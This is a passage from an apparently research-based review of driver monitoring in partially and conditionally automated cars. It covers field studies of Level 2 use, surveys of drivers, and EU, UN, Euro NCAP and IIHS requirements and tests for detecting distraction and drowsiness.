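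Rezaei and Azarmi also describe DeepTake, an earlier system that used data from the car and from body sensors to predict whether a driver would respond, how soon and how well. These outcomes are better prediction targets than a reviewer's opinion, although few drivers would wear the sensors. A convincing test of any readiness monitor would record its prediction before the takeover request, for drivers who were not in its training data, and then compare it with how they responded.

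### Waking someone to drive

Some Level 3 drivers will fall asleep, perhaps without noticing. Takeover research provides little evidence on this case. Zhang and colleagues found that closing the eyes beforehand added 1.19 seconds to takeover time, based on five studies at most. However, someone who closes their eyes on instruction may be wide awake. They could not analyse drowsiness because many studies did not record it, and they cite a sleeping driver as an example of an extreme case that averages cannot capture.

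Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, slows reactions and impairs judgement even after the eyes are open. It is strongest in the first few minutes and usually fades within about half an hour, though it can last longer after deep sleep or a short night. In studies using a simulated automated car, volunteers reacted more slowly and drove worse after being woken from sleep than when they had stayed awake.

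A check at the moment of takeover can miss the effects of sleep, because someone who has just woken can blink, hold the wheel and face the road within seconds, and so appear available and attentive while still impaired. A system that stored the last half hour of camera data could do better. If the driver's eyes had been closed for ten minutes, it could treat the driver as unfit for some time after waking. At Level 3, the best response to sleep is to alert the driver early, before they reach the deeper stages.

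The owner of a Level 4 car may be in deep sleep when the car approaches the end of its operating domain. Missing the takeover request is not dangerous, because the car can stop by itself, but the owner may accept the request while still groggy. Waking the owner 30 minutes before the domain ends would allow most of the grogginess to pass. At 120 km/h, that is 60 km ahead, and on many trips the owner would barely have fallen asleep. Ten minutes' notice would reduce the distance to 20 km, but the owner would still be partly impaired while driving.

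While a Level 4 car is still driving, its owner could easily take the psychomotor vigilance test on the centre screen. Researchers would first have to establish which score predicts safe driving after waking. If the owner failed, the car could continue to a service area and park. Regulators would also have to decide whether the car may refuse an owner who insists on driving, since Regulation 157 lets a Level 3 driver override the system at any time.

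If a road closure or sudden storm takes the car outside its operational design domain without notice, there isn't half an hour for the owner to wake up properly, so the car has to stop and wait. Test operators in Level 4 prototypes have a harder problem, because the car may not detect its own mistake and so may not issue a takeover request, as happened to the Uber operator in Arizona in 2018.

At Level 5 the takeover problem disappears. If such a car still had a steering wheel, an occupant might choose to drive for pleasure, but the car could wait until they were fit to drive before handing over control.

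## Field recordings and surveys of Level 2 drivers

Researchers have studied how people use Level 2 on ordinary trips by making naturalistic recordings, like those of the 100-Car study, in cars lent to volunteers or in the drivers' own cars. The recordings show where drivers look and what they do with their hands, but usually contain too few crashes to show how dangerous the behaviour is.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

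Between 2016 and 2019, IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90 saloons to people in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that is designed for drivers to hold the wheel and checks this by sensing steering torque. Ian Reagan of IIHS and others published results for the first ten drivers in 2021. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that these drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS later corrected the publication because of errors in the video coding.

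The second figure sounds more alarming than the recordings justify. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a larger study that included the same ten people, reported an odds ratio of 17 for taking both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month compared with manual driving, and about 10 compared with Pilot Assist in the first half. In those last two weeks, the ten drivers used Pilot Assist on highways for a total of about an hour and had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or less than four minutes.

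The larger study covered 29 drivers in three groups, because Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the trial. A 2017 update kept lane centring on in places where it used to drop out, and a 2018 update made the hands-on reminder escalate with colour and sound. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. The researchers counted how often drivers did "visual-manual" activities on highways, such as holding a phone, pressing buttons, eating or grooming.

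| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

The widely quoted finding that drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on comes from the nine people in group C. Hardly any of this distraction was texting, since they spent less than 1% of their time with Pilot Assist manipulating a phone. Merely holding one was much more common.

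Groups A and B were at first less distracted under Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but their distraction under Pilot Assist then increased. This fits the idea that people become complacent as they learn to trust a system. But group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving, or about nine minutes of activities such as eating and grooming. Groups A and C also became more distracted in manual driving over the month (their odds of distraction rose by 39% and 53%), so part of the change may come from getting used to a borrowed car and its cameras. Overall visual-manual activity was reliably higher with Pilot Assist than in manual driving during the same two weeks in only two of the six comparisons.

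Group C differed from the others in several ways. Its members had to drive at least 100 miles a week on highways to join, and they had the newest software. Their training stressed the benefits of Pilot Assist, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that a lot of driving on roads where the system works well may have led group C to relax sooner. That is plausible, but the trial cannot separate the effect of highway driving from those of the other differences.

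### What Tesla drivers learned from reminders

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded 14 people who had never used Level 2 before, each for a month in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only by steering torque. If it detected none, it silently showed a small icon of hands on a wheel, a written instruction and a flashing blue light for up to 15 seconds. It then showed a red icon and sounded a tone. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone while the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

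In 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 of these warnings, roughly one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage, after three seconds on average. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of them.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
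| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Driver's hand on the wheel when the warning began | 80% | 43% |

First reminders rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%. The drivers may have learned to pay attention, since they let fewer warnings escalate. Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating reminders change behaviour and that lockouts deter serious misuse.

The drivers may instead have learned to satisfy the sensor. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if a system trains people to think attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", that is what they will do. Most of the other measurements support this. Mueller and colleagues analysed the video from ten seconds before each warning to ten seconds after it. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of that time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points around first reminders. Glances down or over the shoulder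 rose by 9 points, and so did activities unrelated to driving. After a warning ended, drivers let go of the wheel about a second sooner than they had at first.

The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Multiplying the rates by the shares gives roughly 50 first reminders per 1,000 miles to drivers with no hand on the wheel in week 1, and about 190 in week 4. Over the same weeks, reminders to drivers who were already touching the wheel fell from about 210 to 140. These figures are rough because the cameras could not always see the drivers' hands.

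The sensor may have led drivers to stop holding the wheel. In 52% of first reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the car to detect. A hand was also on the wheel when the warning began in eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. Drivers ended 126 warnings with a knee or another part of the body. People have little reason to keep holding the wheel if they get reminders anyway and can end them with a nudge or a flick of a thumbwheel.

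The warnings also drew drivers' eyes away from the traffic. Drivers looked at the road, mirrors and windows 77% of the time before a first reminder but only 56% of the time during it, because the message appeared on the centre screen. A DMS should display reminders to look up where drivers can read them without looking away from the road.

Both readings are partly right. The drivers had fewer long lapses and more short ones, as did Victor's test-track volunteers when reminded to keep their eyes on the road. Long glances are more dangerous than short ones, so this change could be an improvement. IIHS objects that when short lapses become frequent enough, the attention between them does little good. The Tesla recordings cannot settle this, because Mueller and colleagues looked only at the seconds around warnings and not at whole trips. Darkness and sunglasses also hid the drivers' glances in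 about a third of the first reminders.

### Eyes and hands with Autopilot on

Other researchers have measured glances in Teslas whether or not a warning was sounding. For *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed ten people who commuted for a week in a Tesla Model S on the same busy stretch of interstate. With automation on, the drivers' single glances away from the road were longer, and so was the longest total time they spent looking away in a cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney stress these outliers, which matter more for crashes than a slight change in the average.

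Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, compared glances before and after 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off on a highway, with no emergency. Drivers looked away from the road longer and more often while it was on. Comparing the same person seconds apart removes many differences between drivers and trips, but not the effect of the reason for switching off. Someone about to take an exit or pass roadworks would probably watch the road more closely anyway. The team also used the data to build a statistical model that generates realistic sequences of glances, which engineers can use to simulate how inattention affects crashes.

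The same team then asked whether attention fades the longer Autopilot has been on. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, they filmed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after a driver switched Autopilot on, glances down and to the centre screen rose above 18%, and the share of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Because these changes were immediate, a gradual loss of vigilance cannot explain them. Many of these owners had probably decided to do something else and then switched Autopilot on, or had long since learned that they could let go of the wheel.

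### A hands-free system with a camera

A slight turn of the wheel can satisfy a torque sensor, so the Volvo and Tesla trials provide little evidence about cars that monitor the driver's face. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer of the MIT group recorded one such system in *Drivers' response to automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, for which 14 people each drove a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise for a month. The system used a camera to track the direction of the driver's head and gave escalating alerts when the driver seemed to be looking away from the road.

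The drivers covered 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on and kept both hands off the wheel more than 75% of the time. The system handed back the steering 265 times, about once every 21 miles, for instance when it reached a construction zone or a sensor failed. In the five seconds before these handbacks, 83% of glances were at the road and 5% were down or at the centre screen. These figures are reassuring, but they cover only the moments just before a handback, and the researchers did not compare them with manual driving.

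Afterwards the share of glances at the road fell to 68%, and glances at the instrument panel rose from 8% to 27%. Drivers were apparently checking what the car had just done at the moment they had to steer. Those with their hands off the wheel needed 2.4 seconds on average to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with a hand on it. At 105 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds.

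In all of these cases, the car warned the driver that the system was disengaging. The drivers who hit obstacles on Volvo's test track got no such warning, and the Cadillac recordings don't show whether a camera helps people notice a mistake the car has not detected. The recorded drivers also had better driving records than average, since MIT excluded anyone with a police-reported crash or two or more traffic convictions in the past year.

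### Does automation cause the distraction?

Drivers decide when to switch Level 2 on, so a link between its use and distraction does not show that Level 2 causes distraction. They may switch it on because they want to use a phone, or because the road is easy and they would have used one anyway. Larger collections of recordings also show the link but do not remove this problem. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) combined four sets of naturalistic recordings and found that drivers did other things while driving more often, and for a larger share of the time, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off.

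The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research body set up by the American motoring association AAA, had earlier published a Virginia Tech analysis with mixed results. Among people driving their own cars, cruise control and lane keeping used together were associated with 50% higher odds of doing any task other than driving, and 80% higher odds of doing a visual or manual one. A second group of drivers showed no such pattern, but they showed signs of drowsiness in 5.4% of the sampled periods with both systems on and 3.4% with neither (AAA, 2020). There were too few dangerous events linked to drowsiness to analyse. Either the automation made people sleepy or sleepy people switched it on, and the DMS would need to detect the drowsiness in both cases.

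AAA suggested that the two sets of drivers were at different stages of learning their systems. A trial by the AAA Foundation (2023), in which 30 drivers kept a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks, complicates that explanation. The drivers triggered more warnings as they gained experience, but their multitasking may have increased whether the automation was on or off, as it did for two of the Volvo groups.

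For the AAA Foundation's ongoing study, *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), Virginia Tech is using recordings of more than 230 Level 2 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months, to examine whether people switch the system on because they plan to do something else or are getting sleepy. Its larger sample and newer cars should help address the limits of the MIT trials, which each had 10 to 29 volunteers and used cars from model years 2017 to 2020.

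### What regular users believe

Surveys can show what drivers think the car can do, while cameras record only their behaviour. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports a 2021 survey of 604 Americans who regularly used Super Cruise, Autopilot or Nissan's hands-on ProPILOT Assist.

| Share of users who said that | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
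|---|---|---|---|
| They were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| They texted at least sometimes with the system on (off) | 49% (14%) | 19% (10%) | 44% (18%) |
| Texting was safe with the system on | 60% | 14% | 32% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds was safe with it on | 76% | 27% | 36% |
| The car had surprised them and they had to step in suddenly | 25% | 23% | 48% |

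More than half the users of a camera-monitored system therefore felt able to stop supervising it. Nearly all of them (95%) were thinking of free-flowing highways, where Super Cruise is meant to work. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that marketing plays a part, pointing to the name Autopilot and to Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. The owners surveyed also differed in age, with most Cadillac owners over 50 and a quarter of Tesla owners under 35, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from the design of the system.

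Some of the answers are hard to believe. Ten per cent of Autopilot users said they slept at least sometimes with the system on. Videos of sleeping Tesla drivers exist, but 6% of the same group also said they slept at least sometimes while driving without it. Two thirds of the Tesla owners answered through an online panel, compared with a tenth of the Cadillac owners, and careless clicking may have inflated the reported rates of rarer behaviours. Embarrassment would have lowered them. The differences between answers with the system on and off are more reliable than the percentages themselves, and they agree with the recordings.

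### Annoyance, false alarms and workarounds

Drivers in the same survey mostly accepted being monitored. Of those who had received a reminder to look up or hold the wheel, 18% of Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users and 22% of Autopilot users found it at least somewhat annoying. Across all 604 users, 56% or 57% of each group said reminders were extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention.

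About four in ten Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had at some point locked them out, meaning it switched off and refused to restart, and 54% of these users were at least somewhat annoyed. The real number of lockouts was lower because some users had mistaken an ordinary cancellation, such as one caused by steering, for a lockout. Of the Autopilot users who had experienced a lockout, 32% called the lockout feature extremely helpful, compared with 43% of Autopilot users overall.

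False alarms explain part of the irritation. Nine Autopilot users said that the car had locked them out while their hands were on the wheel, which agrees with what the MIT cameras recorded, and one Super Cruise user attributed a lockout to sun glare on the camera. Other lockouts were clearly justified, including those of two Super Cruise users who had let go of the wheel to pick up dropped food.

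Judging by drivers' own accounts, reminders did not reliably change their habits. Among those who had been doing something else when a reminder came, about a third of ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot users said they now did such things less often, compared with 7% of Super Cruise users. Ten per cent of Super Cruise users and 19% of Autopilot users said they did them more often. Between 2% and 6% admitted to doing something to stop the reminders so that they could carry on, such as strapping a water bottle to the wheel. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to play down misconduct.

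The survey also left out the people most likely to dislike monitoring. Mueller and colleagues wanted regular users, so they surveyed 604 people and turned away 256 who had Level 2 in their cars but never or almost never used it. Some of those 256 may have stopped using it because of the alerts. In the Volvo trial, too, drivers steered manually for more than three fifths of their highway time and used the automation slightly less in the second half of the month, but the researchers did not establish why. A warning system that leads people to switch off Level 2 has not necessarily failed, because they then steer for themselves, but people who switch off a drowsiness or distraction warning lose its protection.

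## Legal requirements and safety ratings

In the EU, carmakers can no longer sell a new car without systems that warn of driver drowsiness and distraction, though drivers can mute the warnings. A national authority must approve each vehicle type before it goes on sale, and approval now requires both systems. A car with a low safety rating can still be sold legally, but ratings are public, so rating programmes can ask for more than the law does.

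### The EU drowsiness warning

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the test for driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) systems. It has applied since July 2022 and covers cars, vans, lorries and buses that can exceed 70 km/h. The system must warn the driver no later than level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), "Sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may warn at level 7. It must switch on automatically above 70 km/h and work by day and night, but only on multi-lane roads with visible markings. The driver can mute the warnings, though they normally return when the driver next starts the vehicle.

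The rule does not require a camera. The Commission recommends that carmakers use steering movements or lane position, but lane centring largely removes these signals. The rule does not require a test with lane centring switched on, so an approved system may have very little information to work with at Level 2.

The Commission accepted that no machine can reproduce a sleepy driver, so carmakers run the main test themselves, with at least ten people in a simulator or on a road with a safety backup. Participants rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. A rating of 8 or 9 normally counts as a miss if the car has not given a warning. Carmakers may replace the ratings with brain waves, PERCLOS or the judgement of three trained video raters if they show that the substitute matches the sleepiness scale.

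The average sensitivity across participants must be above 40%, or about 35% if the test takes place on an open road. Alternatively, a carmaker can show that the lower end of the confidence interval is above 20%. With ten participants, chance has a large effect on the result. If each of ten drivers on an open road becomes sleepy once, four correct warnings are enough to pass, so a system that detects only 30% of sleepy drivers in the long run would pass about 35% of the time.

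The pass mark sets no limit on false alarms. Carmakers must design the system to "avoid or minimise" errors, but the score measures only sensitivity, so a device that sounded every five minutes regardless of what the driver did would score 100%. An approval authority would presumably object to such a device, and buyers would not want it. Even so, approval gives little indication of how much a driver should trust the alarm, because that also depends on the false alarm rate.

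An independent laboratory then checks the carmaker's documents and may ask for raw data. It also runs at least one test in the car, following the carmaker's script, and can repeat a failed run twice. The Commission justified these modest requirements by citing the "relative immaturity of existing technologies" and the indirect way they measure sleepiness.

### The EU distraction warning

Advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW) systems must detect where the driver is looking. Regulation 2023/2590 made them compulsory for new vehicle types from July 2024 and for all new cars, vans, lorries and buses from 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law.

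The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require a car travelling at 50 km/h or more to warn a driver who has looked at the monitored area for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Carmakers may add 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions that they have declared in advance. At 130 km/h, a car covers 126 metres in 3.5 seconds and 181 metres in the extended limit of 5 seconds.

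The monitored area is roughly everything inside the car that is more than 30° below the driver's eye level, such as the lap, the gear lever and the passenger's footwell. It excludes the windows, a 10° margin around them, and anything more than 55° to either side. A driver who stares out of the side window, turns to a child in the back or holds a phone up against the windscreen gets no warning unless the carmaker goes beyond the legal requirement.

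The timer also measures each look separately, so a series of short glances may never trigger a warning. The Commission requires the timer to keep running only through interruptions of up to 50 milliseconds, about the length of a quick eye movement, and lets carmakers decide whether to allow longer ones.

The 6-second limit at town speeds is hard to reconcile with the SHRP 2 recordings, in which long glances were most dangerous at junctions. At 50 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in 6 seconds. The longer limit presumably spares drivers in slow traffic from constant warnings, but it also applies on streets with many cyclists.

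A laboratory needs only one driver to test a car. The driver must not wear glasses, a hat or a mask, or have facial hair other than eyebrows, unless the carmaker agrees. The driver looks at up to 14 places in turn, including each knee, the glove box and the centre screen, once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h. Each look lasts until the car gives a warning or the time limit for one has clearly passed. The laboratory allows an extra half second for measurement error.

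If the car misses a warning, the driver tries again with a different action, and the car fails only if it also misses both repeats. With 28 measurements (14 places at two speeds) and independent errors, a system that misses one long look in ten would pass about 97% of the time, and one that misses one in five would pass about 80% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, since a camera that cannot see the eyes when the driver looks at the left knee will fail there every time. The test is therefore better at finding blind spots than general unreliability. The European Commission explained that it allows repeats because it considers uncertainties inherent in all such systems.

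Carmakers must also submit their own evidence that the system works for a representative part of the EU's drivers, including those with glasses or beards. As with drowsiness systems, they must aim for few false alarms, but the rules set no maximum. In March 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), a proposal modelled on the EU rule, and considered a parallel regulation on drowsiness.

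### Eyes and hands under UN Regulation 171

A car may switch off its EU distraction warning while a Level 2 system with an "appropriate" DMS is running. For many new models, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) determines what counts as "appropriate". UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, which hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules. The regulation covers Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems", and came into force in September 2024.

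The car must monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes, using head direction only as a supplement or when it cannot determine gaze. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, the car has to go through these stages if the driver does not respond:

| Latest time for the car to | After the eyes leave the road | After the hands leave the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Make its first request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road |
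| Strengthen the request | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Order the driver to take control | 13 s | No set time |
| Begin to stop by itself | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 650 metres in 18 seconds. It steers itself throughout, so the delay matters only if the automation makes a mistake over that distance.

The first warning can come after 5 seconds at Level 2, compared with 3.5 seconds in manual driving. The longer delay can be justified when the danger is a car braking ahead, which adaptive cruise control can handle, but not when the driver has to notice something that the automation misses.

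UNECE asks carmakers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as requiring the driver to look at the road for longer before the timer resets, but sets no cumulative limit. Its lockout rule is also lenient, because carmakers are required to block reactivation for the rest of the trip only after the driver's inattention has led the car to begin stopping itself more than once. A driver could therefore sleep through one full escalation, and the regulation would not prevent them from switching the system back on.

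A single general clause covers sleepiness, requiring a way to assess the driver after a long period without input. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement.

### The hands-free amendments

The original regulation required hands on the wheel and left blank paragraphs for hands-free driving, which the first series of amendments filled. These amendments let systems skip hands-on requests and start manoeuvres themselves, according to GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *UN R171* (2024). They took effect in September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The UN's vehicle forum adopted a second series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The second series lets cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-free on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all other roads, including city streets, according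 to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) show that in January China's delegate asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway's delegate asked a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This explains why the amendments came so quickly but does not answer the delegates' request for evidence. Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring in the second series but worried that hands-free driving and car-initiated manoeuvres brought Level 2 too close to automated driving.

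The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning body in Brussels, objects that the main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead, which a driver can do with their mind elsewhere. The Volvo test-track experiments support this, but they found no sign that holding the wheel helped, so the objection applies to Level 2 supervision in general. Carsten and colleagues' conclusion that hands-free driving increases inattention is a better argument against these amendments in particular.

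ETSC also complains that no EU agency collects crash reports on assisted driving, whereas the American regulator does. Without them, Europe would struggle to answer the Chinese question even after several years of use.

The next dispute concerns a proposed supplement to the first series, which would let cars drop hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier between the two directions, and no junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level. Unlike motorways, they may be open to cyclists and pedestrians, who would be so rare that a bored driver might not expect them. The working party sent this supplement to a vote in November 2026, after China had called the concept incompatible with its road classes and Norway had asked what the safety benefit was.

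### Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024) applies to cars tested from January 2026, though Euro NCAP warned that small details of this version might still change. It gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring:

| Driver state | What the car must detect | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away lasting 3 to 4 s | 5 |
| Short distraction | Glances away adding up to 10 s within 30 s | 5 |
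| Phone use | Repeated glances at a phone in set positions | 5 |
| Impairment | Drowsiness at KSS 7 or above (2 points); alcohol or drugs (2 points) | 4 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 s | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 s or more | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for 6 s, or no look at the road within 3 s of a warning | 2 |

The protocol goes well beyond EU law. It covers looking at mirrors, side windows and rear passengers, and it tests both drivers who lower only their eyes and drivers who turn their heads. Half the points for detecting phone use depend on difficult positions, such as a phone held up in front of the instruments or the windscreen. A driver who looks at a phone for 1.5 seconds at a time, with half a second on the road in between, would accumulate 10 seconds of looking away in about 13 seconds, but a timer designed to meet EU law might never react.

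A car that only warns the driver can earn at most 7.5 of the 25 points. For the rest, it must make its safety systems more sensitive, for instance by giving a collision warning or braking at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. A car travelling at 80 km/h covers 4.4 metres in that time. The change must take effect within a second of the driver looking away, long before any distraction warning. Victor and colleagues had proposed linking safety systems to the driver's attention in this way to deal with short, badly timed glances. For glances at mirrors and instruments, the car earns points only for the extra sensitivity, so carmakers have less reason to warn drivers who are checking their mirrors. If the driver is unresponsive, the car must slow to below 10 km/h or stop while staying in its lane or moving to a safer one.

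Carmakers must show that the system works for drivers aged 16 to 80, of both sexes, with all skin types and with eye openings from 6 to 12 mm. It must also work with face masks, long beards and clear glasses. It is allowed to fail when the driver wears dark sunglasses or a hat, or has a fringe over the eyes, as long as it tells the driver within ten seconds. These requirements address some concerns about bias in gaze tracking, but carmakers supply the evidence themselves in a dossier, and Euro NCAP does not publish error rates for each group in the protocol.

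In the spot checks described in Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the laboratory picks at random at least half of the gaze positions that the carmaker claims to cover, excluding mirrors and instruments, and the test driver wears a randomly chosen accessory. The warning may be off by 0.2 seconds for a long glance and by 2 seconds either way for short glances and phone use. To imitate sleep, the test driver closes their eyes for up to 7 seconds. The checks do not use drowsy, drunk or drugged drivers. Euro NCAP relies on the carmaker's dossier for these conditions and reserves the right to investigate, so the points for detecting drunk drivers are among the least tested in the protocol.

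Euro NCAP's procedure, unlike the EU rules, includes a check for false alarms. A tester drives each car on public roads and notes every irrelevant alert, and Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw points if it finds a serious problem. The check relies on testers' judgement over a limited drive, and there is no published maximum false-alarm rate.

### Ratings and tests in the US

IIHS rates the safeguards around Level 2 systems. Of the 14 systems it rated in March 2024, one was acceptable (Teammate on the Lexus LS), two were marginal (on the GMC Sierra and the Nissan Ariya) and eleven were poor. To test monitoring, IIHS engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down, took their hands off the wheel, and held a foam block the size of a phone. They expected the car to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds, and to add a third kind or begin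 an emergency slowdown within 20. By 35 seconds, the car should be slowing down. It should also call for help and prevent the driver from restarting the automation for the rest of the drive.

In IIHS tests, Teammate gave its first alerts after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Only GM's system met all the emergency requirements, and three systems took no emergency action. The Mercedes test car had no driver camera, and BMW's system did not react when engineers covered the camera lens.

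A poor overall rating does not necessarily mean poor driver monitoring, because IIHS also scores matters such as whether the automation works without a seat belt. Ford's two systems came very close to meeting the monitoring requirements and fully met those for reminders, yet both were rated poor overall. GM did well on reminders and emergencies, but its lane centring switched off whenever the driver steered, contrary to IIHS's requirements. The ratings apply only to the software version tested. IIHS tested the two Tesla systems before Tesla's recall of December 2023, and it expected rapid improvements across the industry.

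Other American groups had already shown how much the type of sensor matters. In tests that AAA published in 2022, two cars with driver-facing cameras alerted an inattentive driver about 50 seconds sooner on average than two that relied on steering wheel sensors. In 2021 Consumer Reports got a Tesla to drive around its test track with nobody in the driver's seat by putting a small weight on the wheel. These were small tests of particular cars, and drivers could sometimes fool the cameras too, but a 50-second difference is too large to result from the choice of models alone.

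### Why a pass is limited evidence

The rules and ratings differ most in how long they let a driver look down before something happens:

| Test | First alert due at 100 km/h | If the driver still does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| EU distraction rule | 3.5 s | No intervention required |
| UN Regulation 171 | 5 s | Car begins to stop within 18 s |
| Euro NCAP 2026 | 3 to 4 s | Points for an emergency slowdown |
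| IIHS 2024 | 10 s, in two forms | Car begins to slow within 35 s |

A system that passes all four spot checks has shown that it can time how long an alert driver, following instructions, looks at a target or keeps their eyes shut before the alarm sounds. A drowsy driver's eyelids droop and recover, and a distracted driver's eyes move between the phone, the road and the mirror. The system may detect these behaviors equally well, but the spot checks cannot show whether it does.

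The tests also do not measure what the driver does after the alert. A driver may look up, see nothing wrong and look down again, or may not understand that the car is about to hit something. A carmaker can pass every check on timing with a message that draws the driver's eyes to the centre screen, as the Tesla recordings showed. Measuring the driver's response would require exposing a large sample of ordinary people to an unexpected event, which is expensive for a test that a laboratory must repeat on every new model.

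Euro NCAP runs its warning checks without adaptive cruise control or lane centring, so they test monitoring in a car that a person is driving. Cars with a Level 2 system can earn points for monitoring only if they score at least half marks in Euro NCAP's separate assisted driving assessment. This makes it harder for a car with a good camera but a poor Level 2 system to earn those points, but it does not show that people will supervise the automation for an hour.

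### No federal rule in the US, and a separate standard in China

The US has no federal standard for driver monitoring, although the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major crashes, has called for better monitoring in Level 2 cars. The nearest equivalent is a mandate in the 2021 infrastructure law, in which Congress gave NHTSA until November 2024 to require technology that detects impaired drivers. NHTSA missed the deadline, and in its February 2026 report to Congress it judged the technology's error rates still too high.

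US law gives carmakers at least two years to comply after the final rule, so even a rule issued at the end of 2026 would not bind them before the end of 2028. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* is therefore wrong to predict a compulsory American rollout by 2027. The rule would concern impairment, so a car could comply by measuring alcohol in the driver's breath without detecting that the driver is reading a phone.

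In *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, Popa (2026) contrasts the EU's decision to make cameras compulsory with a US official's remarks that same week. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, questioned whether driverless cars still need manual controls. The two positions concern different cars, although Popa presents them as opposite answers to one question. A Level 4 car without a steering wheel has no driver to monitor. Level 2 cars do, but in the US neither the EU's warning requirement nor Regulation 171 applies to them. Their drivers depend on what carmakers choose to install under pressure from ratings, recalls and lawsuits.

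China is writing its own compulsory standard for Level 2, and its industry ministry published a draft for comment in September 2025. In January 2026, the Chinese delegate told the UN working party that China was following Regulation 171 closely while developing the standard. China's questions there suggest that it will not simply copy the hands-free amendments. Its objection to highway-like roads also suggests this, because a system approved for those roads in Europe would have no equivalent category in China.

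### Cameras, data and false alarms

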